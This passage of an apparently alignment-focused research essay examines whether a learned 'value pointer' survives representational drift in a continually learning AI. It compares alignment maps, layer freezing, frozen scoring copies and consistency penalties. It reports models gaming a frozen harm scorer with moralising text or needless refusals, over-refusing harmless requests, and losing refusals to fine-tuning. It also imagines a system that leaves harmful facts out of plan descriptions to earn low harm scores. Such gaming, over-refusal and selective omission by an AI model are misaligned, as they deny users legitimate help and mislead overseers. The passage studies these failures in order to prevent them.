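Carrying readouts between separate models is harder, and it gives a rough idea of how much change a linear map can handle. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained a pair of maps between models of different sizes from the same family, one upward and one downward, with a penalty if one failed to undo the other. To move a sparse autoencoder to the larger model, they carried its detection directions with the downward map and its writing directions with the upward map, which amounts to the two rules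 above. Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on a Pythia model with 70 million weights did about as well on the 160-million-weight version as a probe trained there. Steering was less reliable, as vectors that make a model answer in another language transferred well between two Gemma 2 models for some languages and poorly for others.

Sadeghi and Becker found a similar difference between three models from different developers. They fitted maps on 12,800 neutral texts and compared each carried direction with the target model's own. The carried probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the AUC above chance, but only 65 to 79 per cent of the separation *d′*. The carried steering directions kept 44 to 93 per cent of their effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons, though most of those comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria they had set in advance.

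They also applied the wrong rule on purpose, moving probes with the steering rule. Probes moved into Gemma this way kept at most 17 per cent of their AUC above chance, and one fell below chance. The loss was smaller in the other pairs, so engineers who made this mistake might not notice it.

A network should usually be easier to connect to its retrained successor than to a model from another company. But after years of learning, a system might differ from its original version as much as one model differs from another.

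### What the map does not carry

A carried pointer copies the old one, including its mistakes. If the old pointer fails to distinguish flourishing from looking happy, the new one will too, however many clips engineers use. Alignment can't correct that error, but refitting on good labels could.

The map also fails when the concept changes. Suppose again that retraining moves the video game characters from (0, 0) to join the real people at (2, 0). No function of the new activity can separate the two groups, so least squares gives both the average of their old scores. With equal numbers of each in the unlabelled clips, everyone scores 1, exactly the old cutoff. With ten real people for every game character, everyone scores 1.8, and the pointer accepts them all. The map's error on the game characters would be large, but there are so few of them that it would barely raise the average error.

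The choice of unlabelled inputs matters for the same reason. Least squares gives most weight to activity that is common and varies a lot. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48 to 70 per cent of the variation in activity on new neutral texts, but only 13 to 47 per cent on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. The carried probes still worked, because a probe needs only the part of the activity that it reads. Engineers cannot count on this for a rarer or subtler concept, so they would do well to include many scenes of people's lives among the unlabelled clips.

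Dingeto points out that realignment corrects only how a probe reads the network's activity, and cannot help if the network does not store the right content. In one experiment, Dingeto trained networks to bring their activity closer to a reconstruction made from a written description of that activity. The networks predicted text as well as before, but they had lost the content, so even newly fitted probes could not find it and no alignment map could have recovered it.

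### Moving stored averages

Researchers in continual learning have faced a version of this problem with image classifiers. Some classifiers store the average activation vector of each class they have learned and assign a new image to the class with the nearest average. These averages go out of date when the network trains on new classes, and they can't be recomputed because the classifiers keep no old images.

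In 2020, Lu Yu and colleagues proposed semantic drift compensation, which estimates how far each stored average has moved from the movement of the new images. It records every new image's activity before and after training, and then moves a stored average *μ* by

*Δμ* = Σ *wᵢ*(*h′ᵢ* − *hᵢ*) / Σ *wᵢ*

The weight *wᵢ* is largest for images whose old activity was closest to *μ*, the old class's average. In 2024, Gomez-Villa and colleagues replaced this local average with a learned map from the old space to the new one, which they fitted on the new images and then applied to the stored averages. Because an average is a point rather than a direction, the shift *b* applies to it, and *μ* moves to *Aμ + b*.

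How well both methods work depends on what the network learns next. If it has learned animals and moves on to vehicles, few of the new images will lie near the average for rabbits, so the estimate of where that average has moved will be poor. Engineers who maintain a value pointer have an easier task because they can choose unlabelled clips that resemble the ones the pointer is about.

### Readouts that relearn from their own output

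A brain cannot keep a copy of its old network, yet the circuits that read a drifting region continue to work. Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, analysed long-term recordings from the posterior parietal cortex of mice. The activity that represented the animals' position and movement drifted over days and weeks, but the drift was much more constrained than expected by chance, so a weighted sum of the neurons' activity could still recover both. Part of the drift still degraded any fixed readout over time, so the downstream circuits must adjust without a teaching signal.

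The readout also has to adjust to drift that can speed up or slow down. According to van der Veldt and colleagues, regular visits to the same environment accelerate drift in the hippocampus, which handles recent experience. One experiment found that exploring new places slowed drift in mice's representation of a familiar place, but theoretical work on artificial networks suggests that learning extra tasks would speed drift up.

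Michael Rule and Timothy O'Leary proposed a mechanism in *Self-healing codes* (2022) and tested it in simulations. Many neurons carry overlapping information and only a few change at a time, so a readout neuron's output stays almost right from one day to the next and can act as the teaching signal. The readout neuron strengthens its connections from neurons that are active when it is active and weakens the others, so it gradually gains input from newly tuned neurons and loses input from those whose tuning has drifted away. Another process holds its overall activity steady so that the connections do not strengthen without limit. If the readout neurons together represent the animal's location, connections among them also help by correcting a neuron whose signal disagrees with the rest.

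To see why redundancy matters, suppose a pointer averages 100 units that each signal flourishing. Every day, one of them switches to something unrelated and another unit elsewhere takes over its job. A frozen pointer would have no useful units left after 100 days. A pointer that relearns daily from its own output starts each day with 99 good units, which is enough to identify the lost unit and its replacement.

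A readout can learn from itself only if something, such as neighbouring readouts, cleans up its raw score before that score becomes the target. Byrnes's assessors lack this step, so they do not change between corrections.

Checking readouts against their neighbours can catch one that drifts alone, but it can miss a group that drifts together, because the group can stay consistent. If every neuron in a map of a circular track came to represent the spot one metre further on, the neurons would still agree with one another, but all would be wrong. Engineers could train readouts for flourishing, health, friendship and fear to check each other, but these could also drift together because they would all read from the same changing network.

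### Decoders that recalibrate themselves

Engineers already maintain readouts of drifting neural activity in people with paralysis. An intracortical brain-computer interface records activity through electrodes in the person's cortex, and a decoder turns it into cursor movements or text. The recordings change over days, so users normally have to stop and copy set text or aim at set targets to give the decoder new labels.

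Jarosiewicz and colleagues removed that interruption in 2015 by assuming, after each selection, that the user had been aiming for the key they chose. Their participants typed for hours to days without losing control of the cursor. Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, worked with a participant who communicated through attempted handwriting. A language model corrected the decoder's text, and the corrected text served as labels for updating the decoder. Accuracy held at about 94 per cent over 403 days.

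The decoder was tracked successfully for more than a year without hand-supplied labels, though in only one participant. The method works because the language model's knowledge of English doesn't depend on the decoder. If the decoder begins to read "a" as "o", it produces strings like "cot sot on mot", and the language model restores the likely words. A pointer to human flourishing has no comparable constraint. Almost any assignment of value to plans is internally consistent, so a drifted pointer doesn't produce recognizable errors like these misspellings.

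### A hundred rounds of small errors

Whether the pointer follows an alignment map or its own output, each round copies the previous round's result. If every copy is off by 1 degree, the total error depends on whether the errors share a direction, as it does for the turns of the concept direction. After 100 rounds, independent random errors combine by the Pythagorean theorem to about √100 × 1 = 10 degrees, while errors in the same direction add up to 100 degrees.

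A probe with a starting AUC of 0.93 would still have an AUC of about 0.93 after a turn of 10 degrees. After 100 degrees its AUC would be 0.40, so it would rank a positive example above a negative one 40% of the time.

Real errors probably mix both kinds, and over enough rounds the systematic part becomes larger than the random part, even if it is small in each round. A random error of 1 degree a round and a systematic error of 0.1 degrees a round each add up to about 10 degrees after 100 rounds. After 1,000 rounds, the random errors add up to about 32 degrees and the systematic errors to 100.

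There is some reason to expect the representation itself to move randomly. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) studied four kinds of simple network that kept training on the same stream of data after they had learned a task. Their performance stayed constant while their representations rotated by diffusion, wandering randomly like a particle in a liquid. The drift came from inputs that the networks had learned to ignore, and it was faster when those inputs were more varied. In three of the four networks, the diffusion rate was proportional to the cube of the learning rate, so halving the learning rate would cut the diffusion rate to an eighth.

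But these networks saw data whose statistics never changed. A system that meets new material will move in whatever direction that material pushes it, possibly for a long time. Even if the representation wanders at random, the error in following it can be systematic. Engineers who fit a large map usually add a penalty that keeps its entries small. Every time the map is fitted, the penalty slightly shrinks it along the same directions, those in which the inputs vary little. A pointer that loses 1 per cent of its weight on such a direction each round keeps 37 per cent of it after 100 rounds. If the pointer started with equal weight on that direction and a strongly varying one, it would by then have turned about 25 degrees towards the strongly varying one. If looking happy varies more in the network's activity than how well a life is going, the pointer would slide towards looking happy even if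 the network never changed.

Engineers can avoid the chain by keeping the original network and fitting every new map directly from it. The pointer then carries the error of only one fit, no matter how many rounds have passed. Each map has to cover all the accumulated change at once, but this may be manageable, since some of Dingeto's successful maps connected networks that had started from different random weights. The greater difficulty is that after ten years, many of the clips would show technologies and ways of life that were absent from the original network's training data. The original pointer would still score these clips, and the new pointer would learn to reproduce those guesses.

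## What does freezing part of the network protect?

Re-location and alignment maps let the network change, then move the value pointer to the concept's new position. Hard freezing instead prevents some of that change by excluding chosen weights from training, so later learning cannot alter them. How much this protects depends on which weights are frozen and how much the parts that keep learning can still affect the inputs to those weights.

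| What engineers freeze | What stays the same | What can still move |
|---|---|---|
| The readout only | The readout's weights | The activity it reads |
| The readout and every layer below it | The score of any given input | The later layers, where the system may form its plans |
| An old core, with new modules trained beside it | The core's response to any given input | The new modules and the behaviour they produce |
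| A complete copy, kept only to give scores | The score of any given text or scene | The whole working network, including how it describes things to the copy |

Freezing only the readout, as Byrnes plans to do for his assessors, gives the least protection. Fel and colleagues measured an extreme case when they trained a 7-billion-weight Mistral model for 400 steps with the gradient passing through a harmfulness probe. The original probe's AUC fell to 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones, while new probes reached 0.83 to 0.87. The original probes for other layers had lost accuracy from about the sixth layer upwards, so switching to one of those would not have helped.

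### Freezing the layers below the readout

A network computes its activity at layer *k* by applying its layers in order, and the readout then scores the result:

*h_k(x) = f_k(… f₂(f₁(x)) …)* and *s(x) = w · h_k(x)*

If training never changes *w* or any of the layers *f₁* to *f_k*, a given input *x* always gets the same score, so the ranking, scale and cutoff all stay right. The layers above *k* can change in any way without affecting the score, because the readout takes no input from them.

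Freezing guarantees the same readout for the same input only if engineers freeze every weight on every path from the input to the readout. If they freeze layers 10 to 15 because the concept seems to be there, but leave layers 1 to 9 free, the frozen layers still compute the same function, but their inputs change as the earlier layers learn. In a brain, higher regions also send signals back to lower ones. A brain-like AGI might do the same, and then learning elsewhere in the network could affect any frozen region.

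Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, calls a frozen group of units "exposed" if trainable weights still feed into it. Aguilar tested the effect of exposure on a small image classifier trained first on photographs and then on house-number digits. Aguilar froze the 70 per cent of units that contributed most to the network's activity and cut every connection from a trainable unit into a frozen one. The network kept 57 per cent accuracy on the photographs and reached about 81 per cent on the digits. When Aguilar left those connections in place, freezing the same units preserved less accuracy on the photographs than freezing random ones.

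Engineers cannot easily make such cuts in a transformer, the design behind current language models, because its layers all read from one running total. Aguilar taught 150 generated facts to a language model with 1.7 billion weights, at a learning rate chosen to stress its old abilities. On the worst of three multiple-choice tests, the model's accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.26, where guessing gives about 0.25. Accuracy was 0.36 when Aguilar froze all the attention weights, which move information between tokens, and 0.50 when Aguilar also froze the 35 per cent of the remaining weights in each layer whose changes were likely to disturb the output most. The model learned almost all the facts in every case. Selective freezing saved much of the old ability, but the frozen weights still received input that the trainable weights could change. Freezing everything from the input up to the readout prevents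 this without any cuts, because the running total at layer *k* contains only what the layers up to *k* have added.

### How high the frozen part has to reach

A readout on frozen lower layers is useful only if those layers already represent the concept. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) searched layer 20 of a 32-layer model for features that control broadly harmful behaviour, because researchers usually find high-level concepts in the middle layers. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) found that layers 15 to 19 of a model with 7 billion weights were the most involved in deciding whether to refuse a request. A pointer at layer 20 of 32 would require engineers to freeze more than 60 per cent of the layers, and a pointer for human flourishing might require freezing more.

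Freezing that much can greatly reduce performance on a new task. *MAPS* (2025) adapted a model pretrained on images and text to control a robot. Freezing its language layers brought performance close to zero on one benchmark and reduced it by up to 60 per cent on another, while freezing its vision layers generally helped. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) freezes only the shallow layers while the upper ones learn about robot actions, then unfreezes the whole model for its final task.

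A readout on the lower layers also misses much of what a planner does. If a plan forms in the unfrozen upper layers, the readout responds only to the incoming video. A language model can partly avoid this by writing its plan down, because the text then passes through the lower layers as input, but the readout picks up only what the model has written.

Developers have tried freezing on a related problem, keeping a chat model refusing harmful requests when someone trains it further. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) gave a Llama 2 chat model a short fine-tuning run that removed its refusals. Freezing the bottom six layers during the run preserved most of the refusals, while freezing only the bottom three preserved far fewer. The run used only ten examples, so it provides little evidence about years of learning.

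Freezing scattered parts of the network has worked less well. According to *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026), an earlier analysis found that freezing the neurons most important for safety does not generally protect safe behaviour from fine-tuning meant to remove it. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reports the same conclusion from two earlier lines of work. Aguilar's distinction suggests that the frozen neurons may have failed to protect the behaviour because they were still exposed. Another possible reason is that the network can learn a different route to the same output.

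Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs of such rerouting. They trained a model to give bad financial advice, which normally also makes it give harmful answers on other subjects, while a penalty held down 20 features at layer 20. They also froze all the layers above to keep them from learning to work around the penalty. After one pass through the training data, the rate of harmful answers outside finance had dropped from 38 to 3 per cent. It rose again with longer training, and they traced this increase mainly to other features at or below layer 20, in the layers that were still learning.

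A network can also keep a concept after fine-tuning disrupts the behaviour that depended on it. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment*, a probe for harmful requests still had an accuracy of 0.98 after fine-tuning had disrupted the model's decisions to refuse. This is less of a problem for a value pointer than for a chat model, because the pointer's score drives decisions. But if later layers stopped using that score, a pointer placed where the network recognises harm could work perfectly and have no effect.

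### New modules beside a frozen core

Engineers can add trainable parts to a frozen core so that the system can keep learning. *Dejavu* (2025) keeps a pretrained robot controller frozen and trains a small module that adds a correction to each action the controller proposes. When the module chose actions by itself, the robot succeeded less often. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) combines the outputs of two copies of an image encoder, one frozen to preserve the pretrained representations and one trainable.

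A pointer that reads only the frozen core cannot drift as long as the new modules take input from the core and send nothing back. Some similar-sounding designs do not give this protection. For example, *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) stops the training signal of a new action module from reaching the pretrained network, but the network keeps learning from a second signal, so a pointer inside it could drift.

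Even with a frozen core, the system's behaviour can change while the pointer's scores stay the same. In a design like Dejavu's, the core might output a safe action and score it as safe, and the module's correction could then change it into an action that nothing has scored. New knowledge also collects in the new modules. After years of learning, most of the system's knowledge about a plan could be outside the core, and the pointer would value the plan using only the part the core can represent.

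### Reward read from a frozen copy

Keeping a complete frozen copy lets the working network learn without restriction. The copy and its pointer don't change, and engineers run them only to obtain scores. In *Features as Rewards*, the 12-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 language model learned to make fewer false claims this way. The roughly 20,000 training prompts asked for long factual answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history.

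The researchers first fitted four probes to the activity of the original model, at layer 20 and in two cases also layer 30. One marks the words that make a checkable claim, and another estimates whether the claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model has to keep, withdraw or correct it. The other two probes grade the withdrawals and corrections. All the labels came from a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could usually search the web. The probes were small networks and needed far more labels than the 200 anchor clips imagined earlier. The correction probe alone learned from almost 490,000 graded attempts.

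During training, the student wrote a correction, a frozen copy of the original model processed the text, and a probe scored the copy's activity rather than the student's. The student's reward was this score multiplied by the frozen copy's ratings of whether the text was readable and specific. Since no gradient could pass through the copy into the student, the student could raise its reward only by writing different text.

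After 360 training steps, the full system made 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original model on 999 unseen prompts, with the probes flagging claims at test time and picking the best of 32 attempted corrections. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the trained model's own writing, 13 from the corrections themselves, and 35 from inserting corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it, partly because later sentences no longer built on the mistake. *Features as Rewards* also reports that the untrained model gained about 25 points from inserted corrections. Much of the improvement therefore came from monitoring the model, and less from the reward read off the frozen copy. Gemini also graded the final results, so they would not reveal any mistake it made consistently, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

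The reward probes still worked when the researchers ran them on the trained student's activity. Using the probes to choose the best of 32 corrections gave almost the same success rate whether they ran on the student's activity or the frozen model's, so there is no need to host both networks. However, the student trained for only 360 steps on one task, so it had little chance to learn anything the frozen model had not already learned.

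Fel and colleagues trained a Mistral model to be less harmful, using a frozen copy of the model to score it. Harmfulness fell from 0.70 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the original probe kept an AUC of 0.84. The results were the same when the reward was read from the model being trained, as long as no gradient passed through the score. In this test, blocking the gradient therefore mattered more than freezing the scorer. The harmfulness direction inside the trained model still turned by about 50 degrees when the frozen copy supplied the reward.

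A model can also get good ratings from a frozen scorer in ways nobody wanted. Fel and colleagues found that models trained with a frozen scorer refused 14 to 20 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 2 to 10 per cent for models trained directly against a probe. With much longer training, the frozen-scorer models' answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the scorer rated as harmless.

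### A judge of harm that is older than the technology

Suppose that engineers freeze a copy of a network with a value pointer to "harm to people" and let the working system keep learning. Five years later, hospitals can buy ceiling panels that charge every device in a room without cables, but the panels' magnetic field also stops a common kind of pacemaker. The working system has learned about the panels and their effect on pacemakers. When it considers installing them in every ward, it needs a harm score from the frozen copy, whose training ended before the panels were invented.

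| Description that the system sends to the copy | What the copy can make of it | Likely harm score |
|---|---|---|
| "Fit resonant ceilings in every ward." | An unknown name that suggests soundproofing | Low |
| "Fit ceiling panels that charge devices without cables." | A true account that leaves out the harm | Low |
| "Fit ceiling panels whose magnetic field stops pacemakers." | The harm, in terms the copy already represents | High |

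The frozen copy and its pointer have not changed, yet the same plan can get a low or high harm score depending on how the system describes it. To write the description that mentions the pacemakers, the system must already have recognized them as the fact that matters for harm, so the score depends mostly on the system's own concept of harm, which is not frozen. If training also rewards low harm scores, the system will favour descriptions that omit such facts, even when every sentence in them is true.

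Engineers could avoid words by using an alignment map to carry the system's activity into the copy. They would fit the map on clips that both networks have processed. But the copy responds to a resonant ceiling as it would to an ordinary one, so the map would learn to translate the new concept into the old one and lose the information about the magnetic field. Finding what in the new system corresponds to something the copy can represent is the re-location problem again, this time between the two networks, and it can fail just as silently.

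Released language models show what happens when a network's weights stay fixed while the world changes. *RealFactBench* (2025) found that GPT-4o judged 70 per cent of claims from before 2024 correctly but only 49 per cent of claims from after 2025, although the newer claims may also have been harder for other reasons. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) asked models about laws that had been amended after their training ended. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome about 40 per cent of the time, but its legal reasoning was never correct. Models seldom declined to answer and usually applied the old law with confidence. *LLMLagBench* (2025) describes a case closer to the harm judge, in which a model with outdated medical knowledge gave health guidance with higher, less protective thresholds and no sign of doubt.

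These models answered without outside information, but engineers could supply the copy with documents about new technology along with each plan. Someone would still have to choose the documents, and if only the working system understood an invention well, that system would have to write them. Engineers could train the part that writes descriptions only on accuracy and completeness, so that it is never rewarded for low harm scores. They would then need people who could tell when a description left something out.

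They could also have the system send predictions instead of explanations. Byrnes's world-model is trained only on prediction errors, so its training doesn't directly reward making a plan look good. If it could produce a realistic video of the wards a week after the panels went up, the copy might see that patients were collapsing, even without knowing why. This would work for harms a camera can record, but not for a slow injury that first shows up years later, and the result would depend on which rooms and moments the video covered.

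The copy also cannot check why the system prefers a plan. Fel and colleagues point out that an outside judge can see that a résumé mentions gender but not whether a hiring model's score depends on it. Similarly, if the system chose a plan for a harmful effect that the plan's text doesn't mention, the copy might find nothing harmful in that text.

Engineers could regularly replace the copy with a newer version of the working system, which would have learned about resonant ceilings. They would then have to find "harm to people" in each new copy, using anchor examples or an alignment map, and the errors of those methods could build up from copy to copy. Replacing the copy once a year would leave it up to a year out of date and require finding the concept ten times in ten years. Replacing it every month would cut the maximum delay to a month but require finding the concept 120 times.

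## Can a penalty during training keep the concept where it was?

Hard freezing forbids any change to the chosen weights. A softer remedy lets training change every weight but charges for moving away from the old network. Researchers call the charge a consistency loss, and they add it to the training objective:

*L = L_task + λC*

*L_task* is the loss on the new material, *C* measures how far the network has moved in some respect, and λ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. If λ is 0, the network learns freely, and if λ is very large, it hardly learns at all.

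### What a penalty can hold in place

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, used it in this form, with one such term for every earlier task:

*C = ½ Σₖ Fₖ (θ_new,k − θ_old,k)²*

Here *θ_old,k* is the value of weight *k* at the end of the old task, and *Fₖ* estimates how strongly performance on that task depends on the weight. The penalty barely restricts weights that the old task hardly used. If flourishing had little effect on the old task's answers, the weights that encode it would get a low *F*, and EWC would not protect them.

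Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalises changes to the outputs. Engineers copy the network before the new training starts, run the new material through both versions and compare their answers:

*C = Σₓ KL( p_old(x) ‖ p_new(x) )*

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of output probabilities is from another, and it is 0 when they agree. LwF needs no stored examples, but it doesn't directly constrain the network's internal representations. When the toy network's space rotated and the next layer compensated, the outputs didn't change, so the LwF penalty would have been 0 even though the frozen pointer no longer pointed to the concept.

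Feature distillation penalises changes to the whole activation vector of each anchor example *xᵢ*:

*C = Σᵢ ‖h_new(xᵢ) − h_old(xᵢ)‖²*

The narrowest version penalises only the component along one concept direction *w*:

*L = L_task + λ Σᵢ (w · h_new(xᵢ) − w · h_old(xᵢ))²*

This looks ideal for a frozen value pointer, because *w · h* is the pointer's score. The table gives the size of each of the last three penalties for a single concept anchor that started at (2, 0) in the toy network, where the pointer reads the first number.

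| Change in the network | Output penalty | Whole-representation penalty | Direction penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The space turns by 90°, and the next layer compensates | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Concept inputs move to (2, 3), and the next layer compensates | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Game characters, who are not among the anchors, move from (0, 0) to (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Later layers stop using the first number | More than 0 if the answers change | 0 | 0 |

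The direction penalty is positive for the rotation that would have ruined the pointer and zero for the harmless move to (2, 3). It stays at zero when the game characters join the real people, because it is computed only from the anchors. It also stays at zero when later layers reach their answers by another route, like the rerouting that Ustaomeroglu and Qu saw when they penalised features at one layer.

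The direction penalty adds one training condition per anchor. In a layer of 4,096 units, 200 anchors add 200 conditions, and the other 4,095 independent components of each anchor's vector can change freely. Feature distillation would add 819,200 conditions for the same anchors. Having so few conditions leaves the network freer to learn, but the penalty also constrains it very little on inputs unlike the anchors.

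Engineers can improve coverage without labelling any clips. The penalty compares the new score with the old network's score, so any clip can serve as an anchor, and 10,000 random clips would add 10,000 conditions. But like an alignment map, the penalty would also preserve the old network's mistakes.

### How much movement a penalty allows

A penalty slows movement without stopping it. Suppose that an anchor's score was 2, and that the new material pulls it towards 0 with a cost of *s*². The penalty adds λ(*s* − 2)², and training settles where the sum is smallest:

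*s = 2λ / (1 + λ)*

The score falls to 1 when λ is 1, to 1.8 when λ is 9, and only to 1.98 when λ is 99.

As with alignment maps, errors can build up from round to round. If engineers always compare with the original network, and every round pulls equally hard, the score stays at 1.8. If they compare with the version from the previous round, the score falls by a tenth each round, to 0.70 after ten rounds. LwF makes a new copy of the network before each task, so its small errors can build up in this way. EWC, as Si and Qin ran it, ties the weights to their values after every earlier task. This limits the build-up, but the number of conditions grows as the system learns.

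### Replay keeps the answers but not the code

Replay, which mixes stored examples of old material into the new training, works differently. It requires only that the network keep answering them correctly:

*L = L_new material + L_stored examples*

No term refers to the old weights or the old activity, so the representations can still move away from a frozen pointer.

Si and Qin measured how far replay lets representations move. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on 100 classes of photographs, which they divided into 20 tasks of five classes each. After every task they showed the network the same held-out images from the first task and compared the activity with that of earlier versions. They did this for four methods, with ten networks each:

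- With no protection, the network learned each new task but quickly lost the earlier ones.
- With EWC at a very high strength, the representations barely moved, but the network learned later tasks poorly.
- LwF kept the earlier tasks better than no protection did, and the representations drifted at an intermediate rate.
- Replay, with 300 stored images per class, kept the earlier tasks best and also learned the new ones.

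Yet Si and Qin found that under replay, the similarity between versions fell smoothly as more tasks came between them, at every stage of the network they examined. Performance on the first task stayed high, so this was representational drift in the strict sense.

The later stages drifted faster than the early ones, as in the language-model studies. Under replay, images of the same class still formed clusters, but the clusters moved and changed shape. The similarities between images within one version were much more stable than the activity for any single image. An alignment map would probably work better than a frozen readout for such a network, but Si and Qin tried neither.

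They also trained 256-unit recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one moment to the next, on 18 short cognitive tasks such as comparing stimuli or remembering a direction. Without protection, each new task largely overwrote the ones before it. With 300 stored trials per task, accuracy was at least 0.95 on almost every task at every point in training.

The internal activity still changed. After 17 further tasks, the network's complete path through a trial had a correlation of 0.59 with the original path, though the order of events within a trial was still recognisable in the activity. The average activity of the units was preserved best, with a correlation of about 0.63, and the time course of single units worst, at about 0.43. A pointer that relied on when particular units fire would therefore have degraded more than one that averaged over the trial.

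### What it costs to hold a representation still

The methods in this comparison differ in many ways, so Si and Qin ran a second experiment that changed only one thing. They took the image networks that learned with replay and added a feature-distillation penalty, raising its strength step by step. For first-task images, it penalized differences between the current activity at the last two of the network's four stages and the activity recorded there after the first task.

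Stronger anchoring reduced the final drift but did not change accuracy on the first task, which replay had already preserved. It also reduced accuracy on newly introduced tasks, and across the different strengths, the networks that drifted more learned the new tasks better. Researchers call this conflict between keeping old knowledge and acquiring new knowledge the stability-plasticity trade-off. Although anchoring did not improve performance in this experiment, the reduced drift would itself help a frozen value pointer, which needs the concept to stay where it was.

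The drop in drift may overstate how well the penalty keeps the concept in place, because Si and Qin appear to have measured drift on the same images that the penalty held fixed. A network can keep 200 images fixed while the rest of their class moves, and this measurement would not detect that movement.

Si and Qin list several limits of their study. They didn't match the four methods for retention of old tasks, learning of new ones or total change in the weights, so the comparison doesn't rank them. They treat EWC, which learned later tasks poorly, as an example of near-freezing and not as a fair competitor. The networks always received the task label for each image, and might drift differently without it. The tasks always came in the same order. In the recurrent networks, EWC and LwF didn't learn reliably enough for a comparison, so it's unknown whether the methods would rank the same way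 on drift there.

The penalty in the anchoring experiment changes the whole training problem, so it might hamper new learning for reasons unrelated to drift. Si and Qin therefore leave open whether drift helps a network learn or merely accompanies the weight changes that learning requires. Van der Veldt and colleagues favour the view that drift is a by-product. They had argued that drift is compatible only with methods that don't explicitly prevent weight changes, which fits what Si and Qin saw with EWC.

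Van der Veldt and colleagues raise a further difficulty for a system that learns for years. Ordinary networks gradually lose their ability to learn anything new, even if nothing restricts them. One remedy pulls some weights back towards their random starting values, or resets them, which changes the representations of old tasks. A penalty that holds those representations in place would work against this remedy.

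Si and Qin don't rule out an anchoring scheme that suppresses drift with a smaller trade-off. Their penalty constrained every unit in two stages of the network, and a penalty on a single direction would constrain far less.

### Holding the refusal direction during fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning, even on innocent material, can make a chat model much more likely to answer harmful requests. Developers have tried the narrow penalty on models that lose their safety training in this way. In such a model, harmful and harmless requests produce activity that differs along a particular direction, called the refusal direction. Pushing the activity along this direction makes the model refuse, and removing the activity's component along it makes the model comply.

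Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tracked the refusal direction while fine-tuning three chat models on about 6,700 reasoning problems and 10,000 ordinary dialogues. The direction turned steadily away from where it started, most sharply during the first pass through the data. Their remedy, ProCon, records the component of each training example's activity along the original direction and penalizes any change. It is nearly the same as the direction penalty above, but it uses absolute differences instead of squares, covers every layer, and uses the training examples themselves as anchors.

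A strong penalty throughout training made the models safer, but they learned the task less well. A light penalty barely reduced task accuracy but gave less protection. Du, Fan and colleagues then applied a strong penalty only at the start, when the direction moves fastest, and followed it with ordinary training. They also tried adding 1,000 safety-related examples. The table gives the percentage of attacks that got past the models' refusals, averaged over six kinds of test.

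| Model | Before fine-tuning | No penalty | Light penalty throughout | Strong penalty at the start | Strong penalty at the start, plus safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 6 | 61 | 29 | 20 | 13 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 6 | 71 | 63 | 38 | 9 |
| Qwen2, 7 billion weights | 19 | 69 | 36 | 34 | 18 |

Accuracy on 500 reasoning problems was at most 0.4 percentage points below that of the unprotected models. In this setting, a narrow penalty added a lot of stability with little loss of accuracy, unlike the broad penalty in Si and Qin's networks.

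The safety examples account for part of the improvement. On Llama 2, adding them without any penalty lowered the success rate to 35 per cent. Du, Fan and colleagues explain that the examples help because they cover harmful requests. The fine-tuning data were nearly all harmless, so the penalty held the activity in place for harmless requests but did little to constrain it for harmful ones. A penalty meant to keep the concept of flourishing in place would have the same weakness if its anchors came from whatever the system was learning at the time.

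The early penalty also assumes that training has a clear beginning. Llama 2 and Llama 3 needed the strong penalty for about four passes through the data, and Qwen2 needed it for about sixteen. A light penalty afterwards brought only small and unreliable gains. A system that meets new kinds of material for years may go through many such early phases, and engineers would have to recognise each one in time to strengthen the penalty.

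Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, protect several refusal directions at once. They freeze the model's weights and train small modules that edit its activity. If *P* is the function that keeps only the part of a vector lying along the refusal directions, their penalty is

*C* = average of ‖*P*(*h_edited* − *h*)‖²

The modules can then change everything else about the activity without penalty. Asif and Amiri report how far fine-tuning turned the refusal directions as one minus an average cosine, which the table converts into an angle. Before fine-tuning, 7 per cent of attacks succeeded against the model, a Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights.

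| Strength λ | Turn of the refusal directions | Successful attacks | Score on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 46° | 41% | 0.781 |
| 0.01 | about 40° | 27% | 0.779 |
| 0.1 | about 27° | 12% | 0.772 |
| 0.5 | about 18° | 7% | 0.749 |

This is the stability-plasticity trade-off again, but it is mild at first. Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 removes most of the added risk and lowers the task score by less than 0.01. The next increase in λ lowers the score by more than twice as much and removes less of the risk.

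RefusalGuard can reduce accuracy more when the training data weaken refusal. After the same model was trained on only ten harmful examples, 69 to 75 per cent of attacks succeeded with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that has no such protection, and at most 2 per cent succeeded with RefusalGuard. But the model's accuracy on school mathematics was 67 per cent with RefusalGuard, compared with 76 per cent with LoRA. When the training data were harmless mathematics problems, the difference was less than 2 points.

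Even with the penalty at 0.1, the directions kept turning throughout the run. They had turned by about 14 degrees after 100 steps, 22 after 400 and 27 after 1,000.

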